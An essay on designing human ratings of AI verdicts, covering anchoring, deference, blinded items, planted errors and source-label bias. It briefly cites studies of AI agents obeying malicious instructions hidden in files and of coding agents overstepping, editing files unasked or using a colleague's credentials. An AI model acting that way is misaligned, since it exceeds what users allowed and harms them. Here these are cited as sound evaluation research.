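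How often raters catch a wrong verdict also depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. A company that planted only typing errors in its items would greatly overestimate how well its raters catch errors in general.

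Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition without the AI's figure. The 31% could therefore mean that the figure misled people, or that they didn't understand the definitions and would have failed without it. Results for one table suggest that poor understanding was at least part of the problem. The AI's figure for that table was correct, but seeing why required some knowledge of emissions accounting. Only 21% of participants accepted it, so they weren't approving every figure they saw.

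Large errors are not always easier to catch. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants reviewed a system's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of those with smaller ones. A reviewer can spot a swapped digit because the correct figure is in the table below it, but a badly wrong estimate does not stand out to her if she has no better estimate of her own.

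### Why raters follow a visible verdict

At least four mechanisms could explain these results. Each can produce the same extra approvals, but a designer would need to change different parts of an item to prevent each one.

A rater may anchor on the displayed answer, starting from it and moving too little away. If the bus-lane system scores the quotation's support for the claim as 5 out of 5, a rater who would have chosen 2 on her own may decide on 4 and feel that she has been quite critical. The adjustments in *Putting a human in the loop* fit this pattern. When participants changed an estimate that was at least 26 percentiles off, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, though they may have moved it so little because they didn't know the right answer. An expected score left in a briefing sheet could have the same effect even if nobody asks the rater to approve it, so rewording the question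 won't prevent anchoring.

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This can affect answers to "Is the label correct?", whereas "Does the quotation support the claim fully, partly or not at all?" gives raters no statement to agree with. A company could measure acquiescence by asking half of its raters whether the label is correct and the other half whether it is wrong. If raters are acquiescing, the second group will report more wrong labels than the first.

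The experiments above did not vary the wording in this way, so they do not show how much acquiescence contributes. Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schroeder and colleagues' workers moved towards GPT-4's suggestions without having to approve or reject them. They picked themes from the same list as the unassisted workers.

The wording of a question can also lower the standard that a verdict has to meet. In an early example, from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, researchers showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own choice and asked whether it was reasonable. A person can call a judgement reasonable and still think it is wrong, so the answers show how acceptable people found GPT-4's judgements, which is an easier standard to meet than independent agreement.

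A rater who sees "Supported" may look only for support and stop once she has matched the figures, before she reaches "while the schools were closed". A rater who sees "Not supported" would look for a gap, and might well find the school holidays. Both would have read the quotation and could give a good reason for their answer. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, because the experiments recorded answers and sometimes time, but not which words people read.

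**Saving effort.** Approving a verdict usually takes less work than objecting to it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Even so, the requirement made the AI's figures look more accurate than they would have otherwise, which is what matters in an audit. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones.

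A rater's opinion of AI also affects how readily she follows a verdict. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate. A company that recruits raters from the team that built the system may therefore get more approvals than it would from outsiders. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to participants' later answers.

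### Telling correction from deference

Seeing a correct verdict can help a rater catch an oversight, so higher agreement is not always a defect. Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes chose "no support" because they had not read the passage carefully. In one case, the sentence stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the passage gave both ages as 19. The judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "full support". A judge who saw GPT-4o's label would probably have searched the passage again for support and found the ages.

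To find out whether GPT-4o or the original human judge was right more often, Thakur and colleagues had an independent human judge assess 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For pairs originally judged without visible labels, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. For pairs originally judged with visible labels, the figures were 52% and 37%. If the independent judge is a fair guide, people who moved towards GPT-4o's label would often have improved their answers. However, this was only one person, who disagreed with GPT-4o in nearly half of the cases.

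The agreement rate cannot separate such corrections from deference, in which a rater accepts a verdict she would have rejected on her own reading. In an invented example, a model labels 100 claims, 70 of them correctly. In the first row of the table, raters judge each claim without seeing its label, and an analyst works out whether they agree with the label. The other two rows show alternative outcomes when raters see the label and say whether it is right.

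| | Agreement with the 70 correct labels | Agreement with the 30 wrong labels | Total agreement | Correct human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | 55 | 10 | 65% | 75% |
| Label visible, raters corrected | 70 | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| Label visible, raters often defer | 60 | 20 | 80% | 70% |

Agreement rises from 65% to 80% in both cases, but the raters have become much more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. A company that knows only the 80% can't tell which has happened. The 80% also overstates the model's accuracy, which is 70%, because the raters still accept some wrong labels and no longer reject as many correct ones.

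Very high agreement doesn't show whether seeing a verdict changed the rating either. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may just be deferring to the system, but these two percentages don't show what they would have decided without it. "High risk" doesn't mean that someone is more likely than not to reoffend, and an official who read the same file might have put the prisoner in the same category unaided.

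A better comparison would use the same items in both conditions and randomly assign raters to see the verdict or not. Each item would also need a correct answer established independently of the verdict, either by experts who haven't seen it or by planting errors. The analyst could then compare agreement separately for correct and wrong verdicts. Higher agreement with correct verdicts means that the answers improved, although a rater who approves everything would also produce this result. Higher agreement with wrong verdicts is the evidence of deference. Vicente and Matute's third experiment comes close to this design, with correct answers, systematic errors and a group without advice.

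Thakur and colleagues' re-assessment cannot fill this gap because it covered only disagreements. When a judge accepts a wrong label from GPT-4o, the pair counts as an agreement, so the independent judge never sees it. An independent judge would also have to assess a random sample of the agreements from each condition. If the topics were the same and more of the agreements were wrong when the labels were visible, it would probably be because judges deferred to the labels.

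Subjective tasks are harder because experts may not agree on a correct answer, but a researcher can still show different raters different verdicts on the same item. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did this by showing GPT-4's and Llama's suggestions for the same 200 excerpts to separate groups. An analyst could compare the groups on the themes where the two models disagreed. Both groups should have moved towards the same themes if the suggestions mainly helped workers notice what was in the text. If each group instead moved towards the suggestions it saw, at least some workers were following the label.

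## Redesigning items so that raters judge before they see the verdict

A company that wants independent answers about its model's verdicts can choose from five designs, described below in order of preference. The first changes the question and the second changes the sample, so a company will normally use them together. The other three are for cases where those two are impractical or leave something out.

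### Ask the underlying question with no verdict shown

The rater answers the question that the model had to answer. If an item passes the removal test, the designer can set this up as follows:

1. Write the question and decide which answers will count as agreeing with the verdict.
2. Write down the standard the rater should apply, with a borderline example.
3. Take the verdict out of the screen, the file names and the order of the items.
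4. Check the finished package for leaks.
5. Collect all the answers before matching them to the verdicts.

The bus-lane item then looks like this:

> Claim: The new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth.
>
> Quotation: "Average journey times on the route fell by 20% in August, while the schools were closed."
>
> Does the quotation support the claim? Fully / Partly / Not at all / Can't tell
>
> Which words in the quotation did you base your answer on?

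The last question takes a few seconds to answer and helps an analyst tell whether a rater who chose "fully" had noticed the school holidays.

In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this design to test human verdicts. Computer vision papers often compare outputs from several methods side by side and claim that one, usually the authors' own, is best on some criterion such as sharpness. For 126 questions, two raters saw the outputs in shuffled order, without the method names or the claim, and chose the best one on that criterion. On the 88 questions that both answered, one rater chose the authors' winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, against 32.7% expected by chance. The raters chose the same output on 62 of the 88, and in 15 of those cases it was not the authors' winner. If they had been asked whether the authors' output was the best, they could easily have accepted some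 of those 15 claims. The claims aren't necessarily wrong, though. Agreement with the authors rose when raters also saw a reference image, so some items may have contained too little evidence without one.

A program can do part of the leak check. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in files and other content. Its human raters couldn't see the LLM judges' outputs, and a program checked the rating package for leaked labels. A company could search its own package for the model's name and for words such as "supported", including in file names and hidden fields. That search won't find a leak in the layout, so someone should also try to predict the verdicts from item number, position and length alone. Vu and colleagues shuffled their columns because authors often put their own method last, which could give away the winner. After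 shuffling, the winner came last on 32.0% of the questions in the full set, close to the 32.2% expected by chance. Some questions still contained method names, though, which a rater who knows the field might recognise.

The main drawback is reading time. In *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), five raters compared pairs of AI-written drama scripts without knowing which system had written them. Each judgement included a reason and a quoted line, and the first 480 took 39.9 hours, or about five minutes each. The slowest rater spent 866 minutes on the same 96 pairs that the fastest finished in 237. A claim with a one-sentence quotation should take much less time to judge.

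Blinded raters may also disagree with a verdict because they apply a different standard. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took real sessions with coding agents, cut them off partway and had a model continue them as the user. One LLM judge looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. A human annotator who couldn't see the judge's verdicts disagreed with it on three of ten cases. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The annotator didn't count these edits, although the written rule covered any file.

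The bus-lane item has the same problem. "Cut" implies that the lane caused the fall, but the quotation says only that journey times fell. One rater may accept the quotation as support, while another may answer "not at all". The company has to decide beforehand whether a quotation must support the cause as well as the figure. Otherwise, it will mistake a disagreement about the instructions for an error by the model.

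### Mix accepted, rejected and borderline cases

A mixed sample keeps the choice of items from revealing the verdict. Borderline cases are worth adding because errors are likely to be more common there. The company first sorts the model's outputs into the three groups, using a fixed rule for "borderline", such as low confidence or different verdicts on two runs. It records the size of each group, draws items at random from each, puts them in the same template and shuffles them. Part of the queue might look like this:

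> 14. Claim: The bus lane has paid for itself. Quotation: "Fares on the route brought in £2 million last year."
>
> 15. Claim: The new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth. Quotation: "Average journey times on the route fell by 20% in August, while the schools were closed."
>
> 16. Claim: Most passengers want to keep the bus lane. Quotation: "Of the 40 passengers we asked, 21 would keep it."
>
> For each item: Does the quotation support the claim? Fully / Partly / Not at all / Can't tell

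The model rejected item 14, accepted item 15 and gave different verdicts on item 16 in two runs, but the rater sees the same layout and question for all three items.

For each of three judges, Lim and Neo sampled ten audits: four in which the judge had found the behaviour, three in which it had not, and three borderline ones. An audit was borderline if the judge had called the verdict a tough call or a second judge had given a fairly high score for overeagerness. Ten random audits would often have included no positive case for one of the judges, which found agents using a colleague's credentials in only 1% to 6% of each model's audits. Lim and Neo withheld the verdict, the agent's name and, where it applied, whether the agent had received an explicit rule against the behaviour.

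Lim and Neo then weighted the results by the size of each group. For the judge that looked for unrequested edits, the annotator agreed on seven audits out of ten, but the weighted precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that matched the annotator's answers) was only 0.55. The raw agreement alone might have made those positive verdicts seem more reliable. With ten audits, both figures are very rough, and Lim and Neo intended the check only to detect substantial miscalibration.

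The choice of sample can change the result considerably. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models analyse the same act of war differently when the two countries swap roles. To check the LLM judge that scored these differences, two annotators rated 50 pairs of responses without seeing its scores. The researchers chose half the pairs at random and half for maximal disagreement. Agreement between the main judge and the annotators, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.50 on all 50 pairs and 0.69 on the random half. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.75 on all 50 pairs and 0.81 on the random half.

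The 0.69 is the better guide to the judge's usual performance, while the lower overall figure of 0.50 is a warning about hard cases. Abboud and colleagues were right to report the random half separately, because readers could not have told from the overall figure alone how much of the disagreement came from deliberately choosing difficult pairs.

Including rejected cases can reveal errors that a check of accepted cases would miss. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 records of agents at work, of which they had chosen 119 at random and 100 because three LLM judges disagreed about them. In 60 of the records that could be scored, the human raters concluded that the agent had followed the malicious instruction. The main judge missed 24 of these. A sample containing only the attacks that the judge had detected would have left out all 24. (The 40% miss rate doesn't apply to the whole collection,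 because the sample contains so many disputed cases.)

To use this design, a company has to store rejected and borderline outputs in the same form as accepted ones. It also gets a less precise overall estimate for the same budget. If borderline cases make up 5% of the outputs but a third of the sample, raters spend a third of their reading on cases that hardly affect the total. The design works poorly if the company samples only cases where the model had low confidence, since it can also be wrong when its confidence is high. Every group therefore needs to include ordinary cases drawn at random.

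### Show two opposing verdicts

Some items have too many possible answers for a rater to choose from. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image classifiers, has 1,000 categories, and few people could pick the right one from a list that long. The designer can instead show the rater the verdict being checked beside a competing one, without saying where either came from.

Northcutt and colleagues (2021) examined ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong and proposed a replacement for each. Crowdworkers saw both labels and could choose either, both or neither. On average, they found that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so they did not accept every proposal. The estimate that 3.3% of all labels were wrong is a minimum, because the workers checked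 only flagged labels.

For the bus-lane claim, listing "supported" and "not supported" as two options would add nothing to the first design. Opposing verdicts become useful when each comes with a reason:

> Claim: The new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth.
>
> Quotation: "Average journey times on the route fell by 20% in August, while the schools were closed."
>
> Assessment A: The quotation supports the claim, because a 20% fall is a fifth.
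>
> Assessment B: The quotation does not support the claim, because it covers one month when the schools were closed.
>
> Which assessment is right? A / B / Both are partly right / Neither

The designer pairs the system's verdict with the best available case for the opposite one. The same person or model should then edit both to a similar length and style, because a rater may otherwise recognise the system's usual phrasing. The two should appear in random order, and the sample should include system verdicts in both directions.

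Writing the second assessment takes time, and the rater has more to read. The bigger drawback is that assessment B points out the school holidays. A rater who would have missed them will now take them into account, so her answer may be more accurate, but it no longer shows what she would have concluded by herself. She may also choose whichever assessment is better argued. A weak opposing case will then make the system look good, and a clever one may create doubt about a sound verdict. The design is therefore better for finding errors than for estimating independent agreement. The answer also isn't strictly a measurement, because the verdict is on the screen.

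### Answer first, then reveal

The rater can also record one answer before seeing the verdict and another after. This is useful if the company wants to correct its data as well as measure its model, because seeing the verdict may help her notice something she misread.

1. Collect an answer and a reason as in the first design, then lock them.
2. Show the verdict once the rater has finished the whole batch.
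3. Ask whether she wants to change her answer and, if so, what she had overlooked. Keep both answers.
4. Give a second rater all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without saying which are which.
5. Use the first answers to measure agreement with the model, and the second answers and the second rater's judgements to correct the data.

After the rater has answered the blinded bus-lane item, a second screen might say:

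> Your answer: Partly. Deciding words: "while the schools were closed"
>
> System's verdict: Supported
>
> Keep your answer, or change it to: Fully / Not at all / Can't tell
>
> If you are changing it, what did you overlook or misread?

If she changes her answer to "fully" and can't say what she had overlooked, she is probably deferring to the system.

The procedure comes from forensic science. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, so analysts can interpret it in more than one way. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept an unclear signal because it matches the suspect and dismiss a similar one as noise. In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed that analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and record their conclusions before they see the suspect's profile. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015)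 extended the idea to other forensic comparisons, such as fingerprints, and called it linear sequential unmasking. They allowed examiners to revise the first analysis, within limits and with a record of the change.

A rater can decide whether a quotation supports a claim without ever seeing the model's verdict, unlike a forensic analyst, who eventually needs the suspect's profile to make the comparison. So a company that only wants to measure agreement can stop after the rater's first answer.

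If a company reviews only the items on which the rater and the model disagree, the model's apparent accuracy can rise but not fall, because nobody looks for errors among the agreements. Suppose the rater and the model agree on 80 items out of 100, and a review of the other 20 finds that the model was right about 12. The model's apparent accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. If the company also reviews a random 20 of the 80 agreements and finds that both the rater and the model were wrong about two, it can expect about eight such errors among the 80. The estimate then falls to 84%.

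Lim and Neo reviewed the three disagreements about unrequested edits and decided all three in the judge's favour. This was reasonable, since the judge had applied the rule as written. But the annotator's unwritten exception for comments and documents could also have affected cases where the annotator and the judge agreed. Lim and Neo did keep the blind results in their table, so readers can see the annotator's original answers.

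Zhang and Su used a two-stage review that initially hid human raters' reasons, but not the verdict being checked. Five reviewers read the explanations that LLM judges gave when comparing scripts, and recorded whether each explanation was reasonable and whether evidence supported it. They then saw the reasons five human raters had given earlier and marked which of these the explanation covered. This order was sensible because reviewers who had already read the human reasons would have noticed more gaps in the explanation. However, reviewers saw the judge's explanation from the start, so their first-stage answers are endorsements rather than independent judgments.

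The two stages gave rather different results. For the judge with the most detailed scoring instructions, a majority of reviewers found the explanation reasonable for 30 of 32 pairs of scripts, but its explanations covered only 104 of the 160 human reasons. For the judge with no scoring rubric, the figures were 17 of 32 and 25 of 160. The judge with detailed instructions wrote much longer explanations with more quotations, which may have helped its ratings. On a separate set of 114 pairs, its choices were no more accurate than those of the judge without a rubric (53.8% against 55.3%). Reviewers can evidently find a judge's explanations reasonable even when its choices are mediocre. A company that wanted a blinded answer could ask reviewers to choose a script and write down their own reasons before reading the judge's.

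Vu and colleagues' second screen showed raters the reference image as further evidence but didn't reveal the authors' claim, so raters who changed their answers there can't have been deferring to that claim. If a second screen adds both new evidence and the verdict, nobody can tell which of them changed a rater's mind.

Answering twice takes longer, and the software has to prevent raters from going back. A rater who expects to see the verdict may also rush her first answer. If she sees it after every item, she will learn the model's habits and may start to imitate them, as participants in Vicente and Matute's earlier study did. Revealing the verdicts only at the end of a batch prevents this within that batch, but not in later ones.

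### Plant errors where the verdict has to stay visible

A rater who has to judge an explanation will see the verdict it defends. The company can't make her answer independent of that verdict, but it can find out how often she objects when something is wrong. Suppose the model's real explanation is "Supported. The quotation reports a 20% fall, which equals a fifth." The company could show some raters this altered version:

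> Claim: The new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth.
>
> Quotation: "Average journey times on the route fell by 20% in August, while the schools were closed."
>
> System's explanation: "Supported. Journey times fell by 20% over the whole year, which equals a fifth."
>
> Is this explanation sound? Yes / No. If not, what is wrong with it?

The planted error is "over the whole year". The last question matters because a rater might answer "no" for another reason and still miss the error.

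The steps are as follows:

1. List the kinds of error that the system has made in the past.
2. Insert one error of a known kind into each chosen item and leave the rest alone.
3. Have someone who does not know where the errors are confirm that each altered item is wrong.
4. Include unaltered items that someone has already confirmed as correct.
5. Shuffle both among the ordinary items, and never show one rater both versions of the same item.
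6. Record the results separately for each kind of error.

The third step is easy to skip. Zhang and Su made 120 altered scripts, for example by removing the hook at the end of an episode, and checked that nothing else had changed. When human raters examined 30 of the scripts meant to be worse, a majority confirmed the loss of quality in 27. If the researchers had counted the other three as known errors, they would have blamed raters for missing flaws that most people didn't see.

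The correct items matter because a rater who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Zhang and Su's judge with detailed instructions detected 67.6% of scripts with a planted contradiction or a character who knew too much, and their judge without a rubric detected 66.7%. The two would have looked about equally good without the clean originals, but the first raised false alarms on 13.3% of those and the second on 5.7%.

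Planted errors take time to write, and raters spend part of their time on items that provide no new information about the system. The company also has to remove the altered items before anyone uses the data. It should tell raters that some items contain deliberate errors, although this may make them more careful than in ordinary work.

Beck and colleagues' results suggest that easy planted errors would make raters look more careful than they are. In the bus-lane item, the planted phrase "over the whole year" contradicts the quotation, whereas the model's real explanation misleads by leaving out the school holidays. The company should therefore plant omissions as well as false statements.

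### Dietz's objection to independent scoring

All these designs assume that a person can give a good answer unaided, or at least recognise one. Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire disputes this for complex tasks in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation*. She accepts that people who grade before seeing a machine's score avoid anchoring on it. But when they must condense a long response and a complicated rubric into a single number, she argues, they interpret the rubric differently and overlook relevant information. They may also change their criteria as they go, because some criteria occur to them only when they see certain outputs. Dietz calls the independent approach safer than correcting a visible score, but also slow, tedious and a waste of expertise. She allows a few exceptions, including highly paid assessors such as those who work on TREC.

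Her article reports no experiment comparing the approaches, but some of the studies above are relevant. Zhang and Su's five raters all gave the same answer for only 54 of their first 96 pairs of scripts (kappa 0.558). Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because judging which script is better is partly a matter of taste. Nguyen and colleagues' raters also read long material, but their kappa was 0.851. They had a narrower question, whether the agent had acted on the malicious instruction, and a codebook that settled difficult cases, such as an agent that merely quoted the instruction. Dietz's objection therefore seems strong against overall scores but weaker against specific questions, even about long outputs.

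Dietz proposes a different division of work. People decide which pieces of information a good response must contain, and a language model checks whether each response contains them. She calls these pieces "nuggets". Suppose the company's model writes two-page summaries of traffic studies. A person reads the bus-lane study and lists three facts that any accurate summary has to mention:

> Journey times fell by 20%.
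>
> The figure covers August only.
>
> The schools were closed at the time.

The model then marks each fact as present or absent in every summary. The person never has to choose a score and can reuse the same list for any number of summaries of the same study.

This is a good way to use an expert's time, but the model still makes a verdict that needs checking. It now decides whether a summary mentions the school closure, and it can get that wrong. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact method still missed most of the clinical notes with omissions. The company can use the first two designs to check a sample of these decisions, asking blinded raters, "Does the summary state that the schools were closed?" Answering that question is much easier than scoring two pages out of ten.

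The list also won't catch a false statement that nobody anticipated, such as an invented cost for the lane. If criteria do change as people read, the person should try a draft of the list on a few summaries that won't count towards the results. Dietz's group hopes to save people from reading similar responses repeatedly by matching known nuggets to the text in advance, but a person who sees which facts the model has already matched may not check whether they are in the text.

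Dietz also warns against improving the judge with corrections made while the verdict was visible, since any anchoring in the corrections becomes part of the judge. Abboud and colleagues took roughly this risk when they developed their judge. Twenty annotators saw an earlier version's scores and marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and the researchers used these labels to calibrate the judge's instructions. But they then tested the judge on other pairs with annotators who couldn't see its scores. A company that can't afford blinded ratings throughout could reserve blinded ratings for the final test.

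### Choosing a design

A company can combine several rows of this table in one study, as long as it reports their answers separately.

| Situation | Design | What the answers provide | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater can choose from a short list of answers | Ask the underlying question with no verdict shown | A measurement | Unclear standards, leaks in names or layout |
| The company wants to know about wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances | Add rejected and borderline cases to the first design | A measurement for each kind of verdict | Unweighted totals, samples made up only of hard cases |
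| There are too many possible answers to list | Show two opposing verdicts in random order | A choice between two verdicts | One verdict with a better argument or a recognisable style |
| The company wants to correct its data as well as measure its model | Answer first, then reveal | A measurement followed by an endorsement | Hurried first answers, reviews of disagreements only |
| The rater has to judge the verdict's explanation | Keep the verdict visible and add planted errors | An endorsement and an estimate of how often raters catch errors | Planted errors that are too easy, no correct items for comparison |
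| The output is long and the rubric complex | People list the required facts, a model matches them, and blinded raters check a sample | A measurement of each match | Facts missing from the list, matches shown to the rater in advance |

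## How knowing the source changes ratings

A rater who can't see the verdict may still know which system or person produced the text. In most of the experiments below, people rated a text lower when they thought AI, rather than a person, had written it. The difference was often small, and for some questions there was none.

### Separating the text from its label

Suppose the company wants to know whether its model explains its decisions better than its staff do. If raters see each explanation labeled "AI" or "staff", a higher score for the staff could mean either that they write better explanations or that raters prefer explanations by people.

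A researcher can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text by showing the same texts to three randomly assigned groups of raters, one with no labels, one with true labels and one with false labels. If ratings of the same text differ between groups by more than chance would explain, the labels caused the difference, whereas differences between texts with the same label come from the texts themselves. The group without labels helps to show whether the label "AI" lowers ratings or the label "staff" raises them.

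Many experiments use only part of this design. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies of labels usually show only human-made items, so they can estimate the effect of the label but not of the actual source.

### Literary style

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the full design. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each passage's style. Then 556 people chose which passage in a pair better matched the style.

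Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Haverals and Martin measure bias towards human authorship as the difference between the swapped and true label results, which was 13.7 percentage points. True labels removed the small but statistically significant lead that GPT-4 had without labels.

Part of the 13.7 points may be due to Queneau's reputation, since the labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin found a similar bias in LLM judges with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they didn't test those labels on people. With the original labels, the LLM judges' choices shifted by 34.3 points, so a company can't avoid the problem by replacing its raters with a model.

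One style banned the letter "e", a rule anyone could check, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when they knew it was GPT-4's, and only six of 33 when the label credited it to Queneau. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that a clear rule keeps the label from swaying raters.

### How two effects combine in an unblinded comparison

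Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured the effects of text and label separately. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, but each participant saw only one author label, which appeared on every text whether or not it was true.

In the second of two experiments, with 500 participants, the AI texts scored higher for overall quality than the human ones, by 0.53 standard deviations (d = 0.53). The AI label lowered the score by 0.26 standard deviations (d = −0.26). The mean ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

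| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.95 |

An ordinary unblinded study would collect only the ratings with true labels, 3.67 for people and 3.95 for GPT-4, and would report a 0.28-point lead for GPT-4.

The other two cells show what this figure combines. Under the human label, GPT-4's texts were ahead by 0.46 points, and under the AI label by 0.67, an average of 0.57. The AI label cost the human texts 0.39 points and GPT-4's texts 0.18, an average of 0.29. The unblinded result is the sum of the two averages:

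0.57 − 0.29 = 0.28

The label therefore hid about half of GPT-4's advantage. If GPT-4's texts had been better by only 0.2 points, the same label effect would have wrongly put the human texts ahead by 0.09 points.

The first experiment, with 641 participants, also had a group without labels. GPT-4's lead was 0.48 points in that group and 0.27 with true labels, which again suggests that the labels reduced the measured lead by almost half. The label's effect on overall quality did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.038, when they required less than 0.01). Nearly a third of the original participants couldn't recall which label they had seen. Festor and colleagues excluded them, then repeated the label on every page of the second experiment and added an icon.

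Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited. That fairly describes how people respond to advice, since the text mattered about twice as much as the label. In the second experiment, the label had no significant effect on two of the three kinds of empathy that participants rated. But someone comparing an AI system with people can't ignore a bias about half the size of the difference they want to measure. The texts were also unusual, because the researchers had picked the 50 from each source that earlier readers found most human.

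### When the label affects only flawed texts

A label can also change how readily people notice a mistake. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment: "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance".

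Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labelled as AI and 2.59 when labelled as AI with human assistance. But they averaged 3.35 when labelled as human and 3.37 when labelled as human with AI assistance. Participants who saw either of these last two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they thought less carefully.

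In this experiment, people judged AI no more harshly than an unnamed author, but they judged a human author much more leniently. Without the unlabelled group, the same ratings would have looked like a bias against AI. A company that replaces "System's label" with "Reviewer's label" in the bus-lane item may therefore make its raters less likely to spot an error. It should remove the source without naming another.

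The size of the effect calls for some caution. The difference of almost a full point is far larger than in the advice study. It is also odd that unlabelled comments on a news page did so much worse than comments labelled as human, since many readers would presumably take them for human. People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of the true source. The three LLM judges in the study were largely unaffected by the labels, unlike those that Haverals and Martin tested. An LLM judge's sensitivity to source labels evidently depends on the task or the model, so it needs testing each time.

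### Null results for persuasion and policy support

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran the largest of these experiments for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article's accuracy slightly lower, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The statement had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general.

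It also had less effect on perceived accuracy among people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many respondents had heard little about the technology, so the effect could well be different now.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar null result. Policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a policy expert, or left unlabeled.

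These null results are only partly reassuring for an evaluator, because both studies measured whether a text changed readers' minds about its subject. A rater judges the text itself, which is closer to the question about accuracy, where the label did have an effect.

Raters with expertise may also be influenced by their beliefs about the source. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate research abstracts. Some knew how each abstract had been written and others had to guess. The guesses were unreliable, but readers' beliefs about AI involvement were still associated with their ratings of clarity and credibility. Among those who guessed, beliefs could have affected ratings or the reverse, because a reader who finds an abstract vague may conclude that a model wrote it.

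### The hospital study that found no difference

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated answers to difficult clinical questions, first knowing that the answers came from AI and later without knowing the source. Their median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90), which at first seems to show that source blinding makes no difference.

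But much more than the physicians' knowledge changed between the stages:

- In the unblinded stage, each physician put five questions from her own practice to three AI systems. She wrote the prompts herself, could ask up to ten questions per case and decided when to stop.
- In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new questions. Trained researchers wrote the prompts and gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style. The physician received four answers at once, three from the AI systems and one by a human researcher.

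(The caption of a flowchart describes the questions as the same in both stages, but the methods and limitations sections say that they were different.)

These changes could have hidden an effect of blinding. A physician who can ask follow-up questions will probably get an answer that fits her case better, and the citations were more relevant in the unblinded stage (99% against 86%). If better answers raised satisfaction by 0.3 points and knowing they came from AI lowered it by 0.3, the two stages would have had the same average. The physicians might also have favored answers they had helped to produce, which would have raised the unblinded ratings.

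The study was also small. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that 25 matched pairs could detect a difference of about 0.5 points if the differences had a standard deviation of 1. Having three AI answers per question helps, but the same five people gave all the ratings. An effect like the 0.29 points in the advice study could easily have been missed. The data showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.90), but that doesn't mean there was none.

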